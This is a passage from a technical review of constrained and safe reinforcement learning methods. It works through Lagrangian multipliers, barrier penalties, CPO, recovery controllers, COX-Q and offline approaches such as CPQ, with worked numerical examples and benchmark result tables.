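| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

On Button and Push, the gradient update was the only method to meet the stricter limit, and the PI update had the highest reward of those that met the looser one. On Goal, no method met the looser limit. Across all sixteen comparisons, including the running tasks, the gradient update was the best method within the limit in seven, the PI update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. Only one task, a two-legged walker, had the same best method at both limits, so testing only one limit can favour either update.

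The gradient update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the other two methods did so in 9 each. But costs varied widely between runs. For HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some of its runs were far over the limit.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the changing ranks to the trade-off between reward and cost, which they plotted using the fixed multipliers. On Circle, reward drops steeply as the allowed cost goes below about 20 but hardly changes above that. On Button, the curve is nearly straight. When the curve is straight, as in the example with rewards 0 and 1, a tiny change in λ moves the policy from one end to the other, so a fixed multiplier should be especially hard to set on Button.

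The study provides less evidence about PID control itself. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues mostly used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. By the formula, an excess of 10 adds only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term, and the integral term needs 1,000 updates at that excess to reach 1. The gradient update had a step size of 0.035. Unless the software scales the costs differently, the PI multiplier was much slower, which could explain why it missed the stricter limit in five of the eight tasks. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting.

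### A penalty before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that a multiplier responds only after a violation. If λ is zero and the cost is rising toward the limit, dual ascent leaves λ at zero until the cost crosses the limit. This fairly describes the start of training. But they also describe the penalty as zero whenever the constraint holds, which isn't generally true. The multiplier stays positive for some time after a violation, and it is usually positive at the best policy too.

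Their method replaces the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit. If g is the cost minus the limit and τ is a setting that the designer chooses, the penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²,

and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope τ. The slope has the role of λ. With τ = 5 and a limit of 2 falls, it is 0.2 at 1 fall, 2 at 1.9 falls and 5 from 1.96 falls upwards. An extra reward for exploration also switches on near the limit.

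With one constraint and no exploration reward, Yang and colleagues' bound on the loss from using the barrier is 1/τ, so a larger τ gives a tighter bound. τ must also exceed the right multiplier, which is 15 for the two gaits. With τ = 5, the barrier's slope never gets that high, and the fast gait still scores higher. With τ = 20, the slope reaches 15 when the policy is 1/300 of a fall below the limit. No realistic measurement of cost is that precise, and an error of 0.1 falls could change the slope from 0.5 to 20. The designer therefore still has to choose a τ that depends on the scale of the reward.

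Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and stable training. They also state that Lagrangian methods accumulate more total violations than theirs, by a margin that grows without bound as training continues. That can't be true in general if the total counts only costs above the limit, because a Lagrangian run that eventually stays under the limit has a finite total.

The derivative term in PID control also acts before a violation, but it responds to how fast the cost is rising instead of how close it is to the limit. Suppose the number of falls rises from 0.5 to 1.5 under a limit of 2, with the integral term at zero and K_P = K_D = 1. The proportional term is then −0.5 and the derivative term is 1, so λ is 0.5.

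A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* calculates how strict the limit must be to keep the robot safe for an entire episode with a given probability. For a 5 per cent chance of any unsafe step in a 100-step episode, the average chance per step must be at most 0.05 per cent. The paper's primal-dual method works only if some policy can achieve an average below that limit.

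## Collecting data online and the violations it causes

The controllers in the previous section adjust λ from fresh measurements of cost, and getting those measurements means running policies that may break the limit. Liang and colleagues and Ha and colleagues both collect data throughout training. Their methods depend on five conditions:

- the learner may try out actions
- violations do no lasting damage
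- a sensor or simulator reports the cost of every step
- the system can start again after a failure
- new trials can correct the critic's mistakes

### Where the two methods rely on these conditions

Both methods need the freedom to try actions most at the start, when the policy is untrained and at its worst. In Liang et al., this policy has to act for 50,000 steps before its first update. Neither method can start learning where testing unproven actions isn't allowed, as with drug doses for patients.

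Violations are harmless in Liang et al.'s simulation, and the Minitaur can survive many falls. If a single violation could destroy the robot, a limit on average cost would be the wrong goal, because the robot might not survive long enough to complete the episodes being averaged.

Both methods also need a cost for each transition, which comes from the simulator in Liang et al. and from a motion sensor in Ha et al. Without it, the critic has no training target. A cost reported late is of limited use because it is hard to match to the transitions that caused it. If a technician finds a worn motor after a month, for example, the wear can't be traced to particular steps among millions.

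Restarting is easy in a simulator, where Liang et al.'s agent gets a new map every 15 steps, or about 3,300 times per batch. To restart their robot on a real floor, Ha et al. needed a stand-up controller, a scheduler and sometimes a person. Resets also affect the quality of the data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* describes driving simulations in which the episode continued after an unsafe event. The car could stay off the road for a long time, so the buffer filled with useless unsafe data and learning suffered badly.

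The method of Liang et al. uses new trials to correct its estimated multiplier, and the method of Ha et al. uses them to correct its critics. A fixed dataset provides no new trials, so a wrong prediction about a rare action would not be corrected.

### How violations add up during training

A policy that meets the limit by the end of training may have caused a great deal of harm during training. APDO took 2.25 million steps, or about 150,000 episodes, to reach a reward of 11 within the limit. If the agent had averaged exactly the limit of 0.2 bombs per episode, it would have hit 30,000 bombs in that time. The plain primal-dual method ran for about 500,000 episodes and was still over the limit.

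Early policies tend to exceed the limit because the critic starts with random weights and can't predict danger until the data contain some violations. The multiplier also usually starts at or near zero, so even a correct prediction of danger hardly changes the policy.

Off-policy methods have an additional problem, because the policy that collects the data may differ from the policy that the limit constrains. Suppose a robot has learned to walk 5 cm from the edge of a platform. It is safe in a test without noise, but if exploration noise moves it sideways by up to 10 cm, it will sometimes fall off during training, so its training cost will be higher than its test cost. With an on-policy method, the two costs are the same if the tests use the same noisy policy that collects the data.

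### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions:

C(π_old) + (average of A_C) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence from π_old ≤ δ

A_C is the cost advantage, the extra future cost of an action compared with what the old policy would incur from the same state. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed. CPO averages A_C over states that the old policy visited, because it has no data from the new one. The second condition keeps the two policies similar enough for this estimate to be useful.

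Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest size, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the settings of Liang et al., δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600ε. If ε is only 0.01, the bound allows about 56 bombs above the limit, on a map with eight bombs. To reduce the excess to 0.2, δ would have to be about 80,000 times smaller.

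Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limit if the first policy is within it. They expect this update's steps to be too small in practice, so CPO approximates the update. An untrained robot that falls in most episodes doesn't start within the limit anyway.

### Lyapunov constraints and backward value functions

A Lyapunov constraint turns the limit for a whole episode into a budget for each state. The budget L(s) covers all the cost from state s onwards. It must be at most d at the start and never negative, and in every state the policy must satisfy

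expected cost of this step + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s).

If the starting budget is 0.2 falls and the first action has a 5 per cent chance of causing a fall, the budgets of the possible next states must average 0.15 or less. Each step uses up part of the same budget, so any policy that keeps to the budgets meets the limit of 0.2 expected falls in total.

The difficulty is finding suitable budgets. Chow and colleagues, who developed this approach in later work, derive them from a policy that already meets the limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* notes that their method for continuous control must solve a linear program at every step of policy evaluation. Faster heuristics can replace the linear program, but the guarantee is then lost.

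The same paper proposes a second cost critic that estimates how much cost the agent has accumulated by the time it reaches a state. Adding this estimate to the usual prediction of future cost gives an estimated total for the whole episode, which the policy must keep within the limit in every state.

If the current policy meets the limit, the next one does too, as long as its action probabilities in each state change by no more than

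(d − C(π)) / (2 c_max T²),

where c_max is the highest possible cost of a step and T is the episode length. For a 15-step episode with a limit of 0.2, a current cost of 0.1 and a maximum of 1 per step, the probabilities may shift by only 0.02 percentage points in total. The allowed change shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit. The paper also considers larger updates, with a weaker guarantee.

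### Conservative safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks each action before the robot takes it. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the cost critic predicts the probability of failure.

They deliberately make this critic overestimate. An extra term in its training raises predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer. These effects largely cancel out for actions common to both, so the increase falls mainly on actions that the policy would choose but the buffer rarely contains.

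The program rejects an action if its predicted probability of failure is above

(1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous epoch),

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 per cent and a recent failure rate of 4 per cent, the threshold is 0.0006. If the recent rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative, so an accurate critic would reject every action. The program then takes the action with the lowest prediction out of 100 samples.

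In practice, the agent chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost, even when several actions pass the safety check. As the earlier example with ten actions showed, this favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so the deliberate overestimate must be large enough to compensate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

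χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

The last term is the same as in CPO's bound, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1 and an equal underestimate raises it by as much, so the proof is most useful when the critic already overestimates cost.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning from scratch cannot avoid every failure. They report that their method had up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods in five simulated robot domains.

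### Recovery interventions

Ha and colleagues' stand-up controller acts after the robot has fallen. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a recovery controller that takes over before a fall, when the robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region around its upright pose. The region starts small and grows during training, so the learned policy gradually takes more control.

The recovery controller's actions end up in the training data. If the robot leans too far and the controller takes over to prevent a fall, an ordinary on-policy update treats the controller's actions as the policy's own. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the policy gradient but still uses what happened afterwards to evaluate the policy's earlier actions. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased gradient for the combined behaviour of policy and controller, but the proof gives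 no limit on the number of falls. A separate training term makes the policy imitate the controller, but only in successful recoveries.

They tested the method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a model of the commercial four-legged robot Unitree Go1. The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten seeds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The last row includes falls while training the recovery controller and is calculated from the reductions that Daneshmand and colleagues report.

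| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including recovery training | about 180 | about 18,800 | about 6,200 |

CPO's theoretical bound gave no useful protection on Go1. CPO finished with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit, and caused more falls during training than unconstrained PPO.

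SafeExplorer's advantage depends on already having a recovery controller. If someone has to train one for a single project, SafeExplorer still has the fewest falls on Go1, but CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have far fewer on the other two robots. SafeExplorer earned the highest reward of the three methods on every robot, with 2,698 on Ant compared with 1,153 for CPO. Reusing the controller would also spread the burden of training it over several projects.

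The controller also has to be good. In a test on Ant, it completed 70 to 91 per cent of recoveries. When the controllers for a two-legged walker were poor, training caused about three times as many falls as PPO alone. On Go1, the controller still controlled about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training, and Daneshmand and colleagues intend it to stay active after deployment.

### COX-Q: limiting exploration in an off-policy method

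CPO and SafeExplorer learn on-policy, so they need a lot of new data. In March 2026, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* introduced COX-Q, which is designed to control safety costs during training while reusing old data.

COX-Q builds on optimistic exploration, which trains several reward critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average prediction. The program then shifts the policy's action in the direction that most increases this optimistic estimate. The robot tries promising actions sooner, but the basic method ignores the cost of those actions, so COX-Q changes both the direction and the length of the shift.

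When the predicted cost is within the limit, the direction depends only on reward, according to the paper's text. The pseudocode subtracts λ times the cost gradient there too. When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts with

g_r − λg_c,

where g_r is the direction that increases the optimistic reward estimate and g_c is the direction that increases an optimistic, meaning low, cost estimate. It then checks that the combined direction neither lowers the predicted reward nor raises the predicted cost. If it does either, COX-Q replaces it with the closest direction that does neither.

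Suppose a car's predicted cost is over the limit. Each unit of extra acceleration adds 3 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and each unit of steering left adds 1 to the cost. The policy varies both controls equally.

| λ | Combined direction (acceleration, left steering) | Conflict | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | Cost rises by 1 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 5 | (−2, −5) | Reward falls by 6 | (0, −5) |

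At λ = 1, the corrected direction raises reward by 4.5 without changing cost. At λ = 5, it lowers cost by 5 without changing reward.

COX-Q then uses the cost critics' average prediction to set the length of the shift. If the direction lowers cost, the shift has its full length. If the direction raises cost and the prediction is below the limit, the shift can go no further than the point where the prediction would reach the limit. For example, with a limit of 2.5, a prediction of 2.1 and an increase of 0.8 per unit, the shift can be at most 0.5 units.

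The action isn't shifted if the cost is already over the limit and shifting in that direction wouldn't lower it. This applies to the row with λ = 1 if the cost critics agree, so the car takes its usual action, including the policy's normal randomness. Another rule reduces the maximum shift when the average cost of recent data is above the limit and increases it when the average is below.

To counter underestimation, COX-Q trains five cost critics that each predict a set of quantiles. It pools and sorts their predictions and drops the lowest ones. If the pooled predictions are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, dropping the 2 raises their average from 6 to 7. For reward, it drops the highest predictions instead.

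The exploration rules rely on accurate cost predictions, and the paper acknowledges that the rules don't control cost effectively early in training, when the critics are still inaccurate. Pooling may also make the critics' predictions too similar for unfamiliar actions. The differences between those predictions would then be a poor measure of their uncertainty.

In running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept training cost near or below the limit over ten seeds, while each competing off-policy method exceeded it on at least one task. Optimistic exploration raised training cost compared with using the same critics without it, but the cost stayed within the limit.

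### Training and test results in simulated driving

The paper also tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, where a car had to overtake on a highway or turn left at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Each method trained for 512,000 steps and was then tested on 2,000 episodes. The counts of violations during training cover collisions and leaving the road, and omit the first 5,120 steps.

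PPO-PID is an on-policy method that uses the PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. ORAC explores optimistically without COX-Q's limits on cost, and here it uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

| Scenario | Measure | PPO-PID | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Other test violations | 99 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
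| | Test timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Other test violations | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Other test violations | 94 | 26 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
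| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

At the T-junction, COX-Q had 62 per cent fewer test collisions than SAC-Lagrangian but only 9 per cent fewer unsafe events during training. In overtaking, it had about half as many test collisions as SAC-Lagrangian but slightly more unsafe events during training. CAL had fewer unsafe events during training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, despite more test collisions. Choosing a method by its test results would therefore not have given the safest training.

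The comparison with ORAC is the best evidence for COX-Q's exploration rules, because the two methods differ mainly in how they explore. COX-Q had 48 to 69 per cent fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC. In overtaking, ORAC was too cautious and its car ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 tests, a problem COX-Q avoided. These runs used neither truncated cost predictions nor the rule that adjusts the maximum shift, so neither can explain the difference.

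Each result comes from a single training run. Small differences, such as that between 21 and 28 collisions, could easily be due to chance, and even the larger ones might change with another random seed.

None of the methods came close to the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows one violation in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q collided 21 times at the T-junction, or about once every 95 episodes. During training, it had an unsafe event about once every 70 seconds of simulated driving, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

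COX-Q's exploration rules made little difference in navigation tasks, where costs are rarer. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps. The critics underestimated cost early on, and both training and test costs exceeded the limit. The paper concludes that this underestimation, rather than the way the robot explores, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. It suggests replaying informative transitions more often, which can help only after the robot has collected some violations.

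## Training from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the only data available are records of past operation, because nobody will let an untrained policy drive a car or run a power plant. Learning from these records causes no constraint violations during training, but the policy cannot try new actions and observe the results.

Suppose the cost limit is 5, and the cost critic predicts a cost of 3 for an action that nobody has tried in a certain state, but the true cost is 20. A robot that is still collecting data would soon try the action and discover the error.

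Offline, the policy also learns to prefer the action, but no robot carries it out. Training corrects the critic only on state-action pairs in the dataset, which doesn't include this one. The wrong prediction still enters the target for the previous step, because that target uses the action the current policy would choose. With γ = 0.99 and no other costs, that target is 2.97 when it should be 19.8. Ten steps before the action, the prediction is about 2.7 instead of 18.1.

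Because these predictions are all under 5, a multiplier updated from them falls. More training on the same data makes the predictions consistent with one another but doesn't make them correct.

Overestimating the cost of an untried action does less harm than underestimating it, since at worst it loses some reward. Offline methods therefore tend to steer the policy away from such actions or to assume that their cost is high.

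### Adding a second constraint

Xu and colleagues write the naïve approach mentioned in the first section as a search for the policy with the highest average Q_R that satisfies

average Q_C(s, a) ≤ d

D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ.

Here π_β is the **behaviour policy**, the mix of actions that the dataset contains in each state. D measures how far the learned policy is from that mix, and ξ is a small number that the designer chooses. D can be the KL divergence or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples from two distributions. With one multiplier per constraint, the policy update favours a high value of Q_R − λ₁Q_C − λ₂D.

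The second constraint discourages actions that don't appear in the dataset. But Xu and colleagues argue that if the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that matches the data also repeats the unsafe actions, and may then break the cost limit.

They argue this without a proof, and a small example shows that it depends on ξ. Suppose that in some state, half of the data show a careful action with a future cost of 2, and the other half a risky action with a cost of 10. The average cost is 6 and the limit is 5, so the policy may take the risky action at most 37.5 per cent of the time. At that share, its KL divergence from the data is 0.03. The policy can therefore satisfy both constraints if ξ is 0.05, but not if ξ is 0.01, because it then can't bring the risky share below 43 per cent, where the average cost is 5.4. If 90 per cent of the data showed the risky action, ξ would have to be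 at least 0.82.

Raising ξ brings back the original problem, because the policy can then choose rare actions more often, and the critic has seen little of them. In the half-and-half case, the policy needs ξ = 0.69 to drop the risky action entirely. At that value, if an action makes up 1 per cent of the data, the policy could take it 28 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent at ξ = 0.01.

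These figures also depend on the choice of divergence, which here averages over the policy's actions. The KL divergence in the other direction averages over the dataset's actions and becomes infinite if the policy never takes one of them, so no finite ξ would allow a policy that is always careful. A support constraint accepts any mix of actions that appear in the data, so the conflict disappears wherever the data include a sufficiently safe action.

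*DexDICE* (2026), a method that imitates ten high-reward and ten safe example trajectories, offers some evidence for this. In its experiments, matching the data's distribution pulled the policy toward safe but mediocre behaviour, while a support constraint kept performance high. The method still exceeded the cost limit on 7 of 38 tasks. Xu and colleagues' objection therefore holds for methods that match the data's distribution, but not for every method that stays close to the data.

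### Why safe data alone are not enough

Deleting the unsafe trajectories also removes the conflict, but it discards useful data. Suppose a careful robot earns 5 in each half of a course and stays within the limit. A reckless robot safely earns 10 in the first half, then earns 12 in the second half but crashes. If both pass through the same state at the halfway point, a policy could combine the reckless first half with the careful second half and safely earn 15. Deleting the whole reckless run leaves only the careful run, which earns 10 in total.

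Xu and colleagues call this combination "stitching". Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to filtering in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A filter also ties the policy to one limit, because changing the limit requires selecting data and training again. There may also be too few safe trajectories to learn from. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) develops such a filter. The filter attaches a safety certificate to its selection where it can, and otherwise returns a conservative selection marked as uncertified.

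### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the divergence constraint and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It repeats three steps for each batch.

**Step 1** raises the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions. The cost critic minimises

squared error on the data − α × (average Q_C of unfamiliar actions).

The program finds those actions by sampling several from the current policy and passing them through a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that compresses an action, given the state, into a short code and then reconstructs it. Xu and colleagues train the CVAE on the dataset beforehand, so familiar actions get codes close to a standard normal distribution. The program flags an action if its code is too far from that distribution. The program then raises α until the flagged actions have an average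 predicted cost of 1.5 times the limit.

**Step 2** removes unsafe actions from the reward critic's target, which becomes

r + γ Q_R(s′, a′) if Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ d, and r otherwise.

An action over the limit thus counts as if no reward would ever follow it.

**Step 3** applies the same test to the policy update. The policy maximises the average of Q_R(s, a) over its actions, with Q_R replaced by zero wherever Q_C(s, a) is above d.

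For the untried action from the start of this section, with two familiar alternatives, the result is as follows.

| Action | Q_R | Q_C before step 1 | Q_C after step 1 | Score in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, common in the data | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fast, common in the data | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Untried | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 0 |

Without step 1, the untried action would pass the test and be chosen with a score of 12. The new prediction of 7.5 is still far below the true cost of 20, but it only has to exceed 5 for the action to fail the test.

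CPQ's policy update uses a yes-or-no test on cost instead of a multiplier, which makes it less dependent on the exact size of Q_C. Xu and colleagues tried the usual Q_R − λQ_C in preliminary experiments and found that it worked poorly, because step 1 distorts the cost critic and some of the increase in Q_C spreads to familiar actions nearby.

The test rules out mixing the two gaits from the first section. With a limit of 2 falls, the fast gait fails because it causes 3, so CPQ would use only the careful gait and get a reward of 70 instead of the mixture's 85. If every action that the policy samples in some state fails the test, they all score zero, so the update there can't favor the least dangerous one.

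### What CPQ assumes

The zero in steps 2 and 3 works as a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches its goal, a safe action might have a Q_R of −10, and a rejected action, scored 0, would rank above it. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all nonnegative, but if episodes can end early, it also rewards the robot for prolonging them.

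CPQ also has to recognise unfamiliar actions reliably. Xu and colleagues found that its detector sometimes flags familiar actions, which makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. Missing an unfamiliar action is worse, because the action keeps its low predicted cost. Even a flagged action may keep a low predicted cost, since the target of 1.5 times the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 5, two flagged actions with predicted costs of 12 and 3 meet the target average of 7.5, but the second is still below the limit. The detector checks only actions, because all training states come from the dataset, but a deployed robot can drift into states that the dataset doesn't contain.

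A related gap in the theory is that it does not cover the untried action. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions to the limit. If only one action in a state is flagged, its prediction rises by at least α/2 divided by the action's share of the data. For an action with a 1 per cent share, that is 50α, so α = 0.04 is enough to raise a prediction from 3 to 5. For an action that never appears in the data, the formula would divide by zero, and the theorem excludes this case by assumption. In practice, step 1 should still raise the untried action's prediction, since no data pull it back down, but how far the increase spreads depends on the network.

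A second theorem states that CPQ's policy meets the cost limit in the long run. The cost here is the critic's prediction, which can be wrong even for familiar actions. The theorem also bounds the lost reward, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is at least about 400,000 times the square root of the critics' training error, which is too loose to be informative.

### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated locomotion tasks: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost of each step was the torque applied to the joints, since high torque wears out motors. The limit on discounted cost was 30. Each dataset had 2 million transitions. Half came from a policy trained with CPO to meet this limit, and half from an unconstrained policy that earned more reward but exceeded the limit.

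They compared CPQ with two versions of the naïve approach. BEAR-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to BEAR, an offline method with an MMD constraint. BCQ-Lagrangian does the same for BCQ, which learns to generate actions like those in the data and lets the policy adjust them slightly.

CPQ earned more reward than BEAR-Lagrangian and BCQ-Lagrangian while meeting the limit. In BEAR-Lagrangian, the two multipliers rose alternately as training shifted between the two constraints, which reduced the influence of reward. If both multipliers reach 10, Q_R has only 1/21 of the total weight. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason.

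These tasks suited CPQ because the cost critic could learn from torque at every step, unlike a cost that comes only from rare collisions, and because half of each dataset already contained examples of how to meet the limit. CPQ also worked with other limits in a further test, but three tasks with data from two policies each are limited evidence.

### The DSRL benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provided a broader test called DSRL, with datasets for 38 tasks in robot navigation, locomotion and driving. For each task, they trained many policies with different cost limits and thinned out near-duplicate trajectories, so the data cover a wide range of behaviour.

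The table gives reward and cost averaged over the 23 tasks in their main results, with three cost limits and three random seeds per task. Costs are divided by the limit, so a policy is safe if its cost is below 1. BC-All copies the actions in all the data, while BC-Safe copies only those in safe trajectories. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) predicts actions from the recent history and a requested reward and cost.

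| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| CDT | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.70 / 3.70 | 0.51 / 1.01 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.40 / 2.06 | 0.55 / 2.91 | 0.01 / 0.30 |
| CPQ | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 |

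All three methods with a cost critic met the cost limit on fewer than half of the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks: BCQ-Lagrangian on 6, CPQ on 5 and BEAR-Lagrangian on 3. BC-Safe, which has no cost critic, met it on 13. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit in one task where a car has to press buttons, while in the driving tasks it stayed within the limit by giving up almost all reward.

Liu and colleagues attribute the swings to errors in the cost critic. If it underestimates the cost, the penalty nearly vanishes, and if it overestimates, the policy becomes too conservative. Their Lagrangian methods already used the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, so a better way of setting the multiplier wasn't enough to prevent the swings. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were also noticeably sensitive to the amount of data. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward,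 CPQ's reward dropped sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose.

### Newer uses of the cost critic

Later methods change which predictions go into the critic's training target. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang et al., 2024) trains the cost critic only on actions in the dataset. Its target is c + γV_C(s′), where V_C(s′) summarises the predicted costs of the recorded actions in the next state, giving more weight to the lower ones. The target doesn't use the policy's choice a′, so a wrong prediction for an untried action can't enter it.

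Their method, LSPC, then trains a CVAE to generate actions like those in the data, giving more weight to actions with lower predicted cost. With the weighting parameter at a typical value of 1, an action whose predicted cost is 1 above V_C has a weight of 0.37. A filter would either keep that action at full weight or delete it with the rest of its trajectory. A second network searches for high-reward actions among those the CVAE is most likely to generate.

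*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critic's usual target and extends CPQ's first step instead. Its method, FASP, labels a recorded action unsafe if a violation follows within about 14 steps. A CVAE generates further examples of unsafe and unfamiliar behaviour. FASP raises the predicted cost of these examples, lowers their predicted reward, and then updates the policy with an ordinary multiplier.

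The next table sets both methods against CPQ, again as reward and cost.

| Method | Tasks | New method | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 11 in Safety-Gymnasium | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 3.48 |
| LSPC | 8 in Bullet Safety Gym | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 1.12 |
| LSPC | 9 in MetaDrive | 0.72 / 0.29 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| FASP | 9 locomotion and circling tasks | 0.72 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 2.70 |

On FASP's nine tasks, BCQ-Lagrangian had a slightly higher reward, 0.76, but incurred 8.35 times the allowed cost. BEAR-Lagrangian had a reward of 0.47 and incurred 5.69 times the allowed cost. LSPC stayed within the cost limit on all 28 of its tasks, but its reward was just below zero on the two button tasks.

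The number of steps FASP looks ahead strongly affects both reward and cost. On a task where a car drives in a circle, looking one step ahead gave a reward of 1.03 at 2.4 times the allowed cost. Looking six steps ahead gave a reward of 1.00 at 0.89 times the allowed cost, and 32 steps gave 0.53 with no cost. The best number of steps varied between tasks, so it is one more setting to tune. Like CPQ's proof, the proof that FASP raises the right predictions assumes that the data contain every action concerned.

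Hu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to imitate the data while favouring high Q_R and low Q_C. When the robot acts, it chooses the candidate action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, so the designer can change the limit without retraining. They report better results than earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks. However, their cost target uses the lower of two critics' predictions, which Xu and colleagues avoided because it tends to underestimate cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also learns a cost critic, in a loop that doesn't depend on the reward critic or the policy.

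In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replace the cumulative cost critic with a hazard critic, which predicts the worst future violation instead of the sum of costs. Training increases reward where the hazard critic predicts that a violation is avoidable, and reduces the hazard elsewhere. Each transition trains the policy toward only one of these goals, so the method needs no multiplier to balance them. They report that the method met the limit on every DSRL task they tested.

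The older baselines still perform worse than the newer methods. But LSPC, FASP and Hu and colleagues' method also learn a cumulative cost critic, so the critic itself doesn't explain the baselines' weaker results. The size of the gap is also less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Many of the baseline results in the LSPC and FASP papers are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so their baseline comparisons rely largely on one set of runs from 2023.

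### When the data contain almost no violations

All these methods need examples of what to avoid. If a person stops the robot just before every collision, the recorded costs are all zero, and a critic trained on them predicts zero everywhere, even in states where the robot would have hit the obstacle if nobody had stopped it.

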